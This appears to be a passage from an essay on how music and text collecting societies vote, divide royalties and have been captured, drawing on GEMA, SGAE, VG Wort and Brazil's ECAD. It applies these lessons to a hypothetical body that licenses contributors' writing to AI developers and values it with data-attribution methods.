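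The publisher decides the result in 2,049 combinations. In 2,048 of them, only one of the newspaper and the law firm votes yes, and the publisher can turn that minority into a majority. In the remaining one, the newspaper and the law firm both vote yes, every housing lawyer votes no, and the publisher can supply the missing vote. By the same kind of count, the newspaper and the law firm each decide the result in 2,047 combinations.

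| Member | Votes | Decisive positions | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal publisher | 40 | 2,049 | 33.3% |
| Newspaper | 35 | 2,047 | 33.3% |
| Law firm | 15 | 2,047 | 33.3% |
| Ten housing lawyers together | 10 | 10 | 0.16% |

The housing lawyers have ten of the 6,153 decisive positions. The law firm has less than half the newspaper's votes but just as much power, because power depends on whether a member can complete a majority. A contributor who reads that her society gives "small members 10 percent of the vote" would learn almost nothing about her influence.

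Banzhaf found a more extreme case in local government. The six members of the board of supervisors in Nassau County, New York, had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a majority required 16. Any two of the three members with the most votes could win together, so the other three, who held 5 of the 30 votes, could never change a result.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but real members talk to one another and share interests. If the ten housing lawyers always voted together, as one member with ten votes, they would have one of 12 decisive positions, or 8.3 percent of the power. That is about fifty times what they have when they vote separately. Small contributors may therefore gain more from an association that gets them to vote together than from a few extra votes each. GEMA's delegates could also vote together, but on the most important changes they vote in three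 separate professional groups, where full members greatly outnumber them.

### The case for giving high earners more votes

If the legal society switched to one vote per member, the housing lawyers would have ten of the 13 votes and could pass whatever they liked. They might split the money equally, even though the publisher, the newspaper and the law firm bring in 90 percent of the royalties. Those three would then have good reason to leave, and the lawyers would have little left to sell.

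This objection rests on the general principle that people with more at stake in a decision should have more power over it. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defend a version of this principle in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). If a rule moves a tenth of everyone's royalties into a common fund, a composer who earns €100,000 a year pays €10,000, while an associate who earns €40 pays €4. When a decision is about how to divide income, the income each member has at stake is a sensible measure of how much the result will affect them.

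Income requirements also protect a society from people who join only to take it over. In 2024 GEMA admitted 5,460 new members, more than its total number of full members. If newcomers could vote immediately, one year's intake could outvote the existing electorate. An organized group might need fewer people than that, since turnout is often low, as it was in the 2019 reform vote at SGAE, the Spanish authors' society.

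The danger would be greater for a body that represented everyone who contributes to AI models. One person can open a hundred accounts and have a model write the posts for all of them. According to GEMA's *Tagesordnung für die Versammlung der ordentlichen Mitglieder* (2026), the agenda for that year's assembly, fully AI-generated tracks made up almost 40 percent of daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer in January 2026. A developer that wanted an easier negotiating partner could also pay people to join. The body would need some test to keep out such members.

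But this argument supports only a low earnings threshold. GEMA accepts that someone with two years' membership and €50 in earnings is active enough to serve as a delegate and vote in the assembly. If that test keeps out impostors, a society doesn't seem to need a €30,000 threshold to prevent a takeover. It could also check people's identities and make newcomers wait before voting, without asking what they earn.

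A high threshold would work especially badly for AI contributors, because most would receive very little. Suppose developers paid €20 million a year to a body with a million contributors. An equal division would give each contributor €20 a year, far below GEMA's requirement. If payments were instead proportional to the size of each contribution, the only voters might be publishers and the owners of large archives.

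### When the vote is about behavior

Suppose an AI developer offers the legal society £1 million a year for its members' articles. It will pay only £800,000 if its model must tell every landlord who asks for an eviction notice that the tenant can contest it. If the society divides royalties in proportion to votes, the condition would cost the publisher £80,000 a year, the newspaper £70,000, the law firm £30,000 and each housing lawyer £2,000.

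If votes were weighted by income, the publisher and the newspaper could reject the condition by themselves. They have a lot at stake, but only financially, and the size of their royalties doesn't show how much they know or care about evictions. The housing lawyers see what happens to tenants who never learn that they have a defence, though some of them might also be influenced by the clients that contested evictions bring them.

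If each member had one vote, the lawyers could impose the condition by ten votes to three, although the three large members would bear £180,000 of the £200,000 cost. The lawyers would also be deciding on behalf of people who have no vote under either system. The bricklayer who receives the landlord's letter, for example, could lose his home, which is more than any member stands to lose.

The principle that power should follow stakes supports extra votes for high earners when a society sets its distribution key. But when the society bargains over eviction advice, the same principle would give most of the power to tenants, many of whom have contributed nothing to the model. Someone who defends income-weighted voting on these grounds therefore cannot easily defend letting only contributors vote on model behavior.

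A society could try weighting votes by income on questions of money and counting them equally on questions of model behavior. This would be difficult with an offer like the developer's, where a single licence settles both the price and the condition. The publisher would call it a decision about £200,000 and the lawyers one about evictions, so whoever classified it would choose how votes were counted, and would often determine the result.

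The legal society could avoid that argument by adapting GEMA's separate votes by profession. It could require every AI licence to win two majorities, one weighted by royalties and one with equal votes, and it could add a third vote for a group that represents tenants. The lawyers or the tenants could then block a licence without the condition, and the publisher and the newspaper could block one with it. Each side would have a reason to compromise, perhaps on a smaller discount or a higher share for the members who lose most. If they failed to agree, the society would have no licence to sell, and the developer could look elsewhere for eviction advice.

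## How is the money divided, and can members check it?

After a collecting society sells a licence, it has to divide the fee among thousands of people, most of whom don't know how often anyone used their work. Members can usually read the rules for dividing the fee and can sometimes check the arithmetic, but they can rarely check the figures used in it.

### How a distribution key works

GEMA took in €1.34 billion in 2025. Its costs came to 14.1 percent of that, which left €1.15 billion to distribute. Its income included €319 million from streaming and €185 million from recorded music played in public places. Distribution rules vary by category of use, so a composer's income depends on where people play her music as well as how often.

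Under a typical key, the society multiplies the number of times each work was used by a weight, then divides the money in proportion to the results. Suppose it collects €10,000 and deducts 15 percent, leaving €8,500. One composer has 60 performances with a weight of 1, and another has 20 with a weight of 2. The second composer's performances count as 40, so the first receives €5,100 and the second €3,400. With equal weights they would have received €6,375 and €2,125. A society can therefore move money from one member to another by changing a weight, even if the performances stay the same.

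The most reliable counts come from usage reports, such as concert setlists and radio station logs. GEMA used around 545,000 setlists for its June 2026 payout of live and background music royalties, according to its *Our distribution for 1 June 2026* (2026). Where reports are missing, a society can take a sample or use a proxy. PRS for Music, for example, uses broadcast logs as a proxy for the music played in pubs.

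Deductions also affect what members receive. GEMA cut its commission on online income from 10 to 7 percent, leaving members €30 more of every €1,000 (GEMA, *Significantly higher royalties for music creators*). Minimum payout thresholds, like the one at PRS for Music, mostly delay the payment of small balances.

### A café licence divided by radio logs

Suppose a city's cafés pay €100,000 for music, and the society divides all of it according to radio logs. A composer's quiet guitar pieces make up 2 percent of the music in cafés but only 0.1 percent of the music on the radio, so she receives €100 instead of €2,000. A pop songwriter with 1 percent of café plays and 3 percent of radio plays receives €3,000 instead of €1,000.

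An auditor would find that the society had paid out the full €100,000 and followed its key exactly. The guitar composer could confirm this herself if she had the radio logs. But nobody recorded what the cafés played, so even if the society published its whole key, she couldn't tell whether it was underpaying her or show that her share should have been 2 percent.

A society may also have good data that its members cannot see. If a songwriter's statement lists 600 plays at 50 cents each, she may be able to check the number of plays against her own records, but to check the rate she would need to know how many plays everyone else had.

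Sampling the cafés would remove the bias towards radio hits, but it would make small payments erratic. If researchers noted 1,000 songs at random, each song on their list would earn its composer €100. The guitar composer would get €2,000 on average, and between €1,600 and €2,400 about two-thirds of the time. A composer with 0.1 percent of café plays should get €100, but she would have a 37 percent chance of getting nothing because the researchers never heard her music, and a 26 percent chance of getting at least €200. A much larger sample would help her, but the society would have to pay for it out of everyone's royalties.

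Electronic musicians have a similar complaint about clubs. In *Long-overdue changes to GEMA's categorisation*, written for the techno culture campaign group Rave The Planet, Barton (2026) writes that "those who are counted are paid" and points out that DJs may play a track for months before its official release. A club night may also leave no list of what was played, whereas a concert has a printed programme.

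### Where unclaimed money goes

Sometimes a society knows which song people played but not whom to pay. The writer may never have registered it, or someone may have misspelled the title. Societies commonly divide the unclaimed money among their members in proportion to what each has already received.

Suppose a society collects €1 million in royalties for songs. Half is for songs owned by a large publisher with perfect records, so the publisher receives its full €500,000. The other half is for songs owned by independent songwriters, but the society can match only €300,000 of it to the songwriters who earned it. The society divides the unclaimed €200,000 in proportion to matched royalties, so the publisher gets 62.5 percent of that too. It ends up with €625,000, including €125,000 earned by other people's songs. The independents end up with €375,000, and those whose songs went unmatched may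 get nothing.

GEMA has a rule of this kind for shares of a work that nobody it represents can claim. In several categories, it still calculates a payment for these shares and gives the money to others. Under its distribution plan, as amended in 2026, rightholders who are not full members receive their part as a percentage supplement to their existing payments for the same category and profession. Someone with €10,000 in such payments therefore gets ten times the supplement of someone with €1,000. GEMA distributes the full members' part under the rules for cultural funding instead.

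The best-known dispute over unclaimed royalties arose in the United States. A 2018 law, the Music Modernization Act, led to the creation of the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which issues a blanket licence to streaming and download services for the songs they use. In February 2021, twenty of these services gave the MLC about $424 million in royalties that they had collected over the years but had not matched to an owner. Apple and Spotify together accounted for nearly three-quarters of the money. The services also sent about nine billion lines of usage data.

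The law requires the MLC to look for the owners and to hold unclaimed money for at least three years. After that, it can divide the money among the owners it has identified, according to their market shares. Publishers must pass at least half of what they receive this way to their songwriters. Publishers hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the MLC's board, and songwriters hold four.

Songwriters' groups objected that this gives large publishers a reason not to search hard. A publisher with a quarter of the market would receive 25 cents of each unclaimed dollar, before passing on the writers' share. The incentive is real, but it doesn't show that publishers have acted on it, and some of the missing songs may be their own. The law also gives publishers and songwriters equal numbers of seats on a committee that recommends policies for unclaimed royalties. Anyone can search the MLC's public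 database for a missing song and claim it. An American songwriter who knows about the database therefore has a way to check, unlike the guitar composer.

### GEMA's argument over €50 million

Members can also disagree about a distribution key even when the data are good. Brandhorst (2025) explains in *GEMA-Kulturförderung heute. Und morgen?* that German law requires collecting societies to promote culturally significant works. GEMA spends about €50 million a year on this, mostly from deductions from licence income. It traditionally reserved about 30 percent for "serious" music, which is largely contemporary art music, and 70 percent for "entertainment" music. According to Barton, art music brought in only about 3 percent of the money.

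According to slides that GEMA showed to jazz musicians in March 2026, about 50 jazz professionals fell on the "serious" side of the dividing line because they earned at least €500 from art-music categories. They received an average of €15,500 each in funding. Several hundred others, who qualified only for the entertainment scheme, averaged €1,300.

Defenders of the old system thought art music should get back more than it put in. The Rektorenkonferenz der deutschen Musikhochschulen (2026), which represents Germany's music universities, called the old system one of solidarity for music that the market treats badly. Duderstädt, in *Von Partitur bis Punk*, made GEMA's case that members would remain willing to support the funding if it were open to all genres.

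GEMA put a first reform to its assembly in May 2025. The Bayerische Akademie der Schönen Künste (2025), the Bavarian academy of fine arts, warned that art-music composers would lose 70 to 90 percent of their income. The proposal narrowly missed the required two-thirds majority, according to GEMA's *Music creators shape the future* (2025). Helms and Meurer (2025) report in *Vorbereitungsphase und Anregungen für eine solidarische und pragmatische Umsetzung der GEMA-Reform* that two of the voting groups rejected it; under GEMA's rules, rejection by one group would have been enough to defeat it.

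A revised version passed on 7 May 2026. GEMA will phase it in by 2030, when the assembly will vote on whether to revise it. The table uses the rough annual amounts GEMA gave when presenting the proposal.

| Fund | Annual amount | How GEMA will divide it |
|---|---|---|
| General funding | €35 million | Supplement to royalties for members above a threshold |
| Contemporary Classic Live | €5 million | By the length, instrumentation and venue of art-music performances |
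| Focus Repertoire | €9 million | Equal payments to the highest-scoring works in each genre |
| Focus Impulse | €1 million | Grants for projects |

The money reserved for art music falls from about €15 million to about €5 million, the two-thirds cut that the music universities complained of. That cut overstates the composers' total loss, because they can now also draw on the general fund and compete for money from the other two funds. In one invented example in GEMA's slides, a composer of jazz and avant-garde music receives about 7 percent less from the society, before any money from Focus Repertoire or Focus Impulse. In another, a professor of composition who has received five-figure sums for years will also get less, but the slides don't give the amount.

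This made the reform hard for members to judge. They had the full text of the new rules but could not work out what many of them would lose. Before the 2026 vote, a group of full members and delegates tried to take the reform off the agenda. In their motion, *Hauptantrag auf Absetzung des Antrags von Aufsichtsrat und Vorstand* (GEMA, 2026), they complained that GEMA had not provided reliable simulations for all income groups and genres. They feared losses of up to 85 percent and said the published examples contained no method that members could apply to their own cases. GEMA said it had continuously published extensive information and simulation results, but its own slides offer the examples only as "rough orientation", which supports the members' complaint.

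Some of the uncertainty was unavoidable, because no calculator could predict how a songwriter's work would rank under Focus Repertoire against works that others had yet to enter. Each member may enter one work a year during the pilot in 2027 and 2028. Software will score it on features such as its form, live performances and media attention, and the top 500 works in each genre will receive about €1,000 each in 2027. The society has more than 100,000 members, but with six genres in the first year, at most 3,000 works will receive a payment. The music universities doubted that such small sums would help anyone to start a career.

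Members won some changes. In GEMA's *Änderungsantrag zum Antrag des Vorstands und Aufsichtsrats „Neue Kulturförderung“ zur Förderkommission* (2026), they objected that the assembly would not elect the commission in charge of the new funds. Under the adopted version, the assembly elects it every three years. In GEMA's *Änderungsantrag zum Antrag des Vorstands und Aufsichtsrats „Neue Kulturförderung“ zur Fokusförderung Repertoire* (2026), members asked for the scoring rules to become part of the regulations the assembly votes on. During the pilot, however, the supervisory board still sets those rules and can change them at short notice.

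The treatment of small concerts also changed. GEMA had planned to pay the fee from each art-music concert directly to the works on its programme. The board amended this rule in GEMA's *Antragsänderung zu TOP 15* (2026), and the adopted version pools the fees from concerts that bring in €250 or less. If three hour-long concerts bring in €240, €100 and €50, pooling yields about €2.17 per minute of music, so a 12-minute piece earns €26 at any of them. Under direct payment, it would earn €48 at the first and €10 at the last. In a motion published by GEMA, members defended pooling on the grounds that paying out the smallest sums directly would take disproportionate effort.

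A composer whose royalties fall can also lose her chance of a vote. Under GEMA's 2024 statutes, the income test for full membership is €30,000 over five years. A composer who earns €6,400 a year passes with €32,000. If her royalties fall by 9 percent, the figure in GEMA's jazz example, she earns €29,120 and no longer qualifies. The music universities predicted that fewer art-music composers would qualify, and the website Tiefgang made the same point about young composers in niche genres. How many lose out will depend on the income test as amended in 2026. Even so, a society that bases voting rights on royalties can change who votes by changing its distribution key.

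### What would a key for a model measure?

When an AI developer pays a society for training data, the society faces the same problem. The simplest way to divide the money would be by word count. Contributors could check this easily, but a lawyer's careful page on eviction notices would earn no more than a page of filler. It would also reward people for writing at length or using a model to generate more text.

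A better key might base payment on how much each contribution adds to the model. Computer scientists call measuring this "data valuation". One of their main tools is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied it to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019). A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every order in which the contributors could join.

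Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions about eviction. Two housing lawyers have written explanations of the same notice periods, and a tenants' charity has written about defences. With either lawyer's articles alone, the model answers 30 more questions correctly, and adding the other lawyer's makes no difference. With the charity's articles alone, it answers 12 more correctly. With the charity's articles and those of one or both lawyers, it answers 60 more correctly.

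| Order of joining | First lawyer adds | Second lawyer adds | Charity adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer, second lawyer, charity | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| First lawyer, charity, second lawyer | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Second lawyer, first lawyer, charity | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Second lawyer, charity, first lawyer | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Charity, first lawyer, second lawyer | 48 | 0 | 12 |
| Charity, second lawyer, first lawyer | 0 | 48 | 12 |
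| **Average** | **18** | **18** | **24** |

If the licence fee were €60,000, each lawyer would receive €18,000 and the charity €24,000. The Shapley value divides the credit for overlapping work among the contributors. A simpler method would remove one contributor at a time and measure how much worse the model became. It would value both lawyers at zero because either can replace the other, even though the model would lose 48 correct answers if both were removed.

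The calculation also rewards copying. If the first lawyer opened a second account and posted the same articles there, there would be four contributors, three of them interchangeable and each worth 11.5 questions. The first lawyer's two accounts would together earn €23,000, while the second lawyer's share would fall to €11,500. A society would have to detect duplicates before calculating anyone's share.

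The developer or whoever runs the calculation must also decide what to test. The lawyers' and the charity's contributions are valuable on questions about eviction but might be worth nothing on programming problems. A society that adopted this key would need to vote on the test, because the test determines which contributions count. If the society also used the scores as voting weights, the choice of test would affect who had power.

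### Cost and reliability in large models

An exact calculation requires a result for every possible combination of contributors. Three contributors have eight combinations, including the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. In principle, the developer would have to train a separate model for each combination, which is infeasible for large models.

Researchers have found approximations that need less computation. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), Jiachen Wang and colleagues add up each example's contribution while the model is learning, so they don't need to train it again. Their most efficient version takes little more time than ordinary training. In tests on small language models such as GPT-2, they found that a text could contribute substantially to a model's ability to predict a passage even when the two shared little wording. This matters for the housing lawyers,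 because a model would normally reword their explanations. But the method measures the data's value for one training run, and the developer must choose the test material before that run begins.

Other methods estimate which training texts affected a particular answer. An influence function estimates how the answer would have changed if a given text had counted slightly more in training. Roughly, it compares the adjustment the text makes to the model's internal settings with the adjustment that would make the answer more likely. The text gets credit if the two adjustments are in the same direction.

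Zhe Li and colleagues tested influence functions on language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that they performed poorly in most settings. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom got much better results in *MAGIC* (2025). Their predictions of how a model's outputs would change without part of its training data closely matched what happened when they retrained the model without that data. However, their method needs a separate, compute-intensive calculation for each output it explains. A society could use it to audit a few hundred answers, but it would hardly be practical for dividing the income from millions of conversations.

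In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Tyler Chang and colleagues traced the answers of a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) through a collection of more than 160 billion tokens (pieces of words). They report that their method was better than an ordinary text search at finding passages that influenced the model, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact in the answer. Dividing the money by influence could therefore pay different people for the same answer than dividing it by source. If a chatbot correctly states a notice period, the lawyer who explained it might expect the money, but other pages that mention landlords and dates may have influenced the model more.

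Music licensing has begun to use attribution services. In September 2025 the Swedish collecting society STIM launched a licence for AI music companies that relies on technology from the attribution company Sureel to trace generated music back to human works. The first licensee was a start-up called Songfox.

A generated tune may resemble a song that had little effect on the model, perhaps because both use a common chord sequence, so a service that only compares recordings could credit the wrong songwriter. Measuring influence directly requires access to the model. Researchers at Sony AI and elsewhere tried this in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025). They made a music model partly forget a piece it had generated, then looked for the training tracks it now handled worse. They found the approach workable and tested its consistency, but consistent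 scores can still be wrong, and nobody has a list of the true influences on a generated song to check them against.

Such a key could be even harder for contributors to check than the radio logs. The guitar composer could at least check by listening in a café. A songwriter who received a low influence score would need the training data, the model and a lot of computing power to challenge it. Open training data would help with part of this. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's own models and shows where an answer repeats that text word for word. Anyone can use it, but a match doesn't prove that the document influenced the answer, and the tool can't detect paraphrases.

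A society could instead require developers to give an independent auditor access. The auditor could pick contributors at random, train small models with and without their work, and compare the differences with the scores used to set their payments. This would test the assumption behind the key, which nobody did for the cafés. It would not give every songwriter an exact figure, though, and small models may not behave like large ones.

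## How have collecting societies been captured, and did reform help?

Capture means that a minority of members, the managers or the customers control a society and run it for their own benefit. The best-known case is SGAE, Spain's main society for authors and publishers, which went through two separate scandals, one about contracts and one about royalties. A society that pays for airtime whether or not anyone is listening gives people a reason to air music while the audience is asleep, and Spanish investigators suspected SGAE members of doing this for years.

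### The 2011 raid

On 1 July 2011, less than a day after SGAE's board elections, police raided its Madrid headquarters and arrested nine people, including the long-serving chairman, Eduardo "Teddy" Bautista. The investigation concerned SGAE's digital subsidiary, which contracted out most of its work to a private firm, Microgénesis. According to Wolters Kluwer's *SGAE-gate. Spanish Collecting Society Facing Corruption*, the subsidiary's director, his wife, his sister-in-law and business partners had run or controlled that firm at different times. Investigators suspected it of overcharging and perhaps of billing for work it never did. Firms linked to the executives appeared to have received €26.4 million from the subsidiary between 2003 and 2009. Bautista resigned within days.

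This investigation started with complaints to prosecutors in 2007 from associations of restaurants, internet firms and computer businesses, not from SGAE's members. The associations objected to a levy that SGAE collected on devices that can store copyrighted material.

About ten years later, Spain's National High Court, the Audiencia Nacional, acquitted Bautista and nine other defendants, for whom prosecutors had sought between two and twelve and a half years in prison. Vidal's *Auren secures acquittal for part of the defendants* reports that SGAE had dropped its own accusations because it did not feel harmed. The judges found no proof that the defendants had acted outside SGAE's governing bodies, whose decisions they had carried out.

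The contracts therefore cannot count as fraud. The reasoning also shows that criminal law gives members limited protection. If a board approves a bad contract, a songwriter who thinks it wasted her royalties usually has to persuade other members to replace the board.

### The wheel

The second scandal was about "the wheel", a way of drawing royalties from late-night television. Del Valle (2020) describes the alleged method in *Spain*. A member took an existing composition, changed it slightly or passed it off as new, and registered it under his own name or a relative's. He then bribed a producer to play it in the middle of the night. SGAE charged the channel for its use of music and paid the member royalties.

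The channels could profit too. Music Business Worldwide's *Spanish collection society SGAE, plagued by corruption claims, kicked out* explains that they were often listed as publishers of this music, so part of what they paid SGAE came back to them. The wheel reportedly once received 70 percent of SGAE's television money for barely 1 percent of the audience. On those figures, its music earned about 230 times as much in royalties per viewer as other music on television.

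Police raided SGAE and several regional broadcasters in June 2017 and arrested 18 people. SGAE replied that it had been fighting the practice for years, according to El Plural's *18 detenido en la 'Operación Rueda' contra la SGAE*. In February 2020 the court extended its investigation to 14 television channels, including the public broadcaster RTVE and the two largest private groups, Mediaset and Atresmedia. It was investigating a possible fraud of up to €100 million between 2006 and 2011. These were suspicions rather than convictions, and the line between fraud and sharp practice was not always clear. Bribing a producer is a crime, but a channel that fills its empty hours with music it publishes may only be exploiting a bad formula for dividing royalties.

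SGAE's defence has some support. SGAE had tried to limit how much channels could earn from their own music, and some composers complained about those limits to Spain's competition authority, the CNMC. Wolters Kluwer's *A remarkable case of the Spanish competition authority vs. the collecting society* reports that the CNMC closed the case without a penalty in 2015. Atresmedia and Mediaset later persuaded a Madrid court to annul SGAE's distribution of television royalties for the first half of 2018. Iberian Lawyer's *Miguel Angel Ramos advised ATRESMEDIA and Mediaset España on a landmark case* reports that SGAE had to recalculate more than €10 million for over 40,000 people. SGAE also complained that broadcasters with publishing arms were driving genuine music publishers out of the market, but the CNMC decided in November 2023 not to open a case.

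The broadcasters were customers of the society and also shared in its payouts. GEMA guards against this conflict by keeping most customers off its board, but that rule would not have stopped the wheel. The channels chose what to play at four in the morning, and the society paid royalties for those plays under its distribution key. A body that licensed text to AI developers could have the same problem if a developer also owned a publisher. The developer could choose training data, or the test used to value it, so that part of its licence fee went to its own subsidiary.

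### Expulsion and a failed vote

The pressure for reform came mostly from outside Spain. Large music publishers complained to CISAC, the international confederation, which gave SGAE a list of recommended changes in April 2018. That summer the major publishers asked to withdraw their catalogues. Warner/Chappell's director for Spain and Portugal said its repertoire received about 1 percent of the money collected. On 30 May 2019 CISAC (2019) announced that its members had voted to expel SGAE for a year, citing discrimination between rightholders and unfair distribution. CISAC welcomed the changes that SGAE's new president, Pilar Jurado, had proposed, but SGAE's assembly had not approved them.

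The assembly voted on the reforms in June. *SGAE members vote against reforms demanded by CISAC and Spanish government* (Cooke, 2019) reports that only 1,356 of the 18,000 members with voting rights took part. Of those, 62.78 percent supported the reforms, but SGAE's constitution required two thirds. If every ballot counted once, about 851 people voted in favour and 904 were needed, so the reforms fell about 53 votes short, while 16,644 eligible members did not vote. The board later voted Jurado out, according to Music Business Worldwide.

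SGAE eventually changed its rules, and CISAC readmitted it in March 2021. Legrand (2021), in *SGAE gets re-admitted to CISAC after implementing transformative reforms*, reports that SGAE extended the vote to all members, created a supervisory commission, moved executive power to professional managers and adopted a code on conflicts of interest. It also capped royalties for night-time music at 20 percent and began work on detecting music that the audience cannot hear.

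The cap probably matters most for the wheel, because it limits what cheats can gain even if they aren't caught. But if it allows night-time music a fifth of the television money, that could still be a generous payment for a very small audience.

By 2026 SGAE was a large and respectable society again. CISAC's *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025* reports record income of €393.4 million, more than 140,000 members and a seat on CISAC's board. Administration took 16.57 percent. The number of people receiving money rose by 16.5 percent in one year, which matters more here than the record income because the wheel had concentrated royalties among a few recipients. But a count of recipients doesn't show how much each received. SGAE could settle the matter by publishing night-time music's share of royalties and share of the audience for each channel.

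### Why 500 people can defeat 18,000

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often defeat much larger ones. When a large group wins something, even members who did nothing benefit, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. In a small group, each member's share may be big enough to justify the effort.

Suppose a scheme takes €20 million a year from 100,000 members and gives it to 200 insiders. Each ordinary member loses €200 and each insider gains €100,000. Voting on a reform requires a train journey that costs €80, and each vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. A vote is worth 20 cents to an ordinary member and €100 to an insider, so only the insider has a financial reason to make the trip. Some people would go out of principle, but a society that relies on them will usually have low turnout.

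Low turnout makes it easier to block a change. With 1,356 people voting at SGAE, 453 opponents could stop a change that needed a two-thirds majority. If all 18,000 had voted, blocking it would have taken 6,001. The two-thirds rule protected the existing arrangement whatever the opponents' motives were. Nobody has shown that the members who voted no in 2019 profited from the wheel, and different groups of authors within SGAE were also quarrelling.

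Extending the vote to all members does not solve Olson's collective action problem, since each vote matters even less in a larger electorate. Making voting easier helps more. A member might spend two minutes voting on her phone when only 20 cents is at stake, but she would still need hours to understand a new distribution plan. An association can read the plan once and advise thousands of members how to vote.

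Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, had a different explanation for why members lose control. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, which were committed to democracy but had leaders whom members could hardly remove. "Who says organization, says oligarchy," he wrote. He argued that a large organization needs full-time officials, who learn things that ordinary members don't know, control the agenda and the newsletter, and come to depend on their salaries. Members, meanwhile, are busy and often grateful to leave the work to someone else.

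Collecting societies are especially prone to this because few songwriters can judge a streaming tariff or a contract for rights-management software. At SGAE, Bautista personally chose the head of the digital subsidiary and oversaw most of the society's work. The court found no crime in any of this, but Michels's argument doesn't require one, because honest managers can still end up choosing what the members get to decide.

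Michels thought the process was an iron law. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, described an exception. The International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, had two lasting parties that competed for office, and sitting leaders regularly lost. Printers worked odd hours and spent much of their free time together, so they could organize without the leadership's help. Their leaders also earned about as much as skilled printers, so losing office was less of a disaster.

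Songwriters work separately and earn very unequal amounts. People whose posts train AI models may never have met another member of their society. A society could partly make up for this by paying for opposition candidates to write to all members and for advisers who don't answer to its managers.

Members would find a bad deal even harder to notice if their body bargained over model behavior. The housing lawyers would see their payments fall if managers sold their articles too cheaply. But if the managers dropped the condition that the model must mention a tenant's right to contest an eviction, the payments might rise, and only someone who tested the model would see what tenants had lost.

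### The publishers' share

German authors lost money for decades under publicly available rules. VG Wort, the German society for writers and publishers, collects payments that the law requires for uses such as photocopying and library loans. It generally gave publishers 30 percent of the money for fiction and journalism and half of the money for scholarly works. The publishers were members of the society and helped set the rules.

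Two court rulings upset this arrangement. The first concerned Reprobel, the Belgian society for photocopying, which charged Hewlett-Packard a levy on printers. Belgian law gave half of such payments to publishers. In November 2015 the European Court of Justice held that a country could not give publishers part of the compensation due to authors if the publishers had no duty to let the authors benefit from it, even indirectly.

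In the second case, Martin Vogel, a copyright expert and author of scholarly works, sued VG Wort. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour in April 2016. The court reasoned that a society holds money in trust for those whose rights earned it, and that the law gave these payments to authors. Publishers could claim a share only if authors had validly transferred their claims to them. VG Wort had to ask publishers to return money it had paid them since 2012. Later that year a Berlin court ruled against GEMA in a similar dispute over music publishers' shares.

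Publishers also had a reasonable case for a share of these payments. They pay for editing and printing, photocopying can reduce their sales, and many small firms had already spent the money they had received. Legislators sympathized, and in December 2016 Germany allowed authors to agree, after publication, to share the payments with their publishers. A 2019 EU directive let countries give publishers their own claim to a share, and Germany did so in 2021. Authors must now receive at least two thirds unless the society sets a different division.

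For a scholarly author, the effect on each €100 that VG Wort had to distribute was as follows.

| Rule | Author | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| VG Wort's key before the 2016 ruling | €50 | €50 |
| After the ruling, if the author kept the whole claim | €100 | €0 |
| German law since 2021, at the standard minimum | €66.67 | €33.33 |

Vogel's lawsuit left scholarly authors better off than before, though with less than the court had awarded them. Whether the old arrangement was capture is debatable. The publishers hid nothing, and many authors accepted the split in return for a joint society. But publishers had helped set rules that paid them money the law reserved for others. Neither the authors' votes nor the German Patent and Trade Mark Office, which supervises the society, stopped this, and it ended only after Vogel, a member with unusual legal knowledge, spent about five years in court.

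AI licensing will raise the same dispute wherever a publisher controls an archive of work by many authors. A society that represents both publishers and authors has to decide who is entitled to the fees before it can distribute them. Authors would be better off settling this before publishers come to rely on the income.

### Brazil rewrites the voting rules

In Brazil, a central office called ECAD collects royalties for music played in public on behalf of several associations of composers, performers and publishers. In 2011 the newspaper *O Globo* reported that ECAD had paid about 128,000 reais for film music credited to Milton Coitinho dos Santos, who had not written it. The Senate held an inquiry, and in 2013 the competition authority fined ECAD and six associations a total of about 38 million reais for price-fixing.

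Apart from the false credits, which defrauded the society, critics objected to how it made decisions. An association's weight in ECAD's assembly had depended on the money it brought in, so the largest associations could control ECAD. A law of August 2013 gave each association one vote. It also allowed only original rightholders, such as composers and performers, to vote or hold office within the associations, which excluded publishers. ECAD and the associations had to pass on at least 85 percent of the money within four years, and the law put them under government supervision. ECAD and several associations argued that the state was interfering in private bodies, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2016.

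Brazil went further than Spain in taking power from large members. Its rule on costs is also easy to check, since anyone can compare income with payouts. The voting rule is more doubtful because it gives each association one vote, whatever its size. If one association has 50,000 members and another has 500, a member of the smaller one counts a hundred times as much. A group that could not win control of a large association might gain more influence by founding a small one.

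### The 2014 directive

The EU tried to prevent such problems with its 2014 directive on collective management, the same law that allows societies to restrict votes by income. Societies must publish a yearly transparency report with audited figures. Managers must declare their conflicts of interest every year, and a supervisory body must monitor them. Societies generally must pay out money within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected it. Members can withdraw their rights, and societies can require no more than six months' notice. Each country must have an authority that can punish violations.

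SGAE is an imperfect test of these rules because Spain adopted them two years after the April 2016 deadline, and the police had already made their arrests by then. Still, the powers of supervision seem to have mattered. Cooke writes that the European rules strengthened the culture ministry's position, and that the ministry went to court to force reforms and could have tried to withdraw SGAE's licence to operate. In 2021 SGAE's president said that the ministry's approval of its new statutes and SGAE's return to CISAC were the foundation for a more democratic collecting society. The ministry's influence can't be separated from that of CISAC and the publishers, because all of them were demanding changes at the same time.

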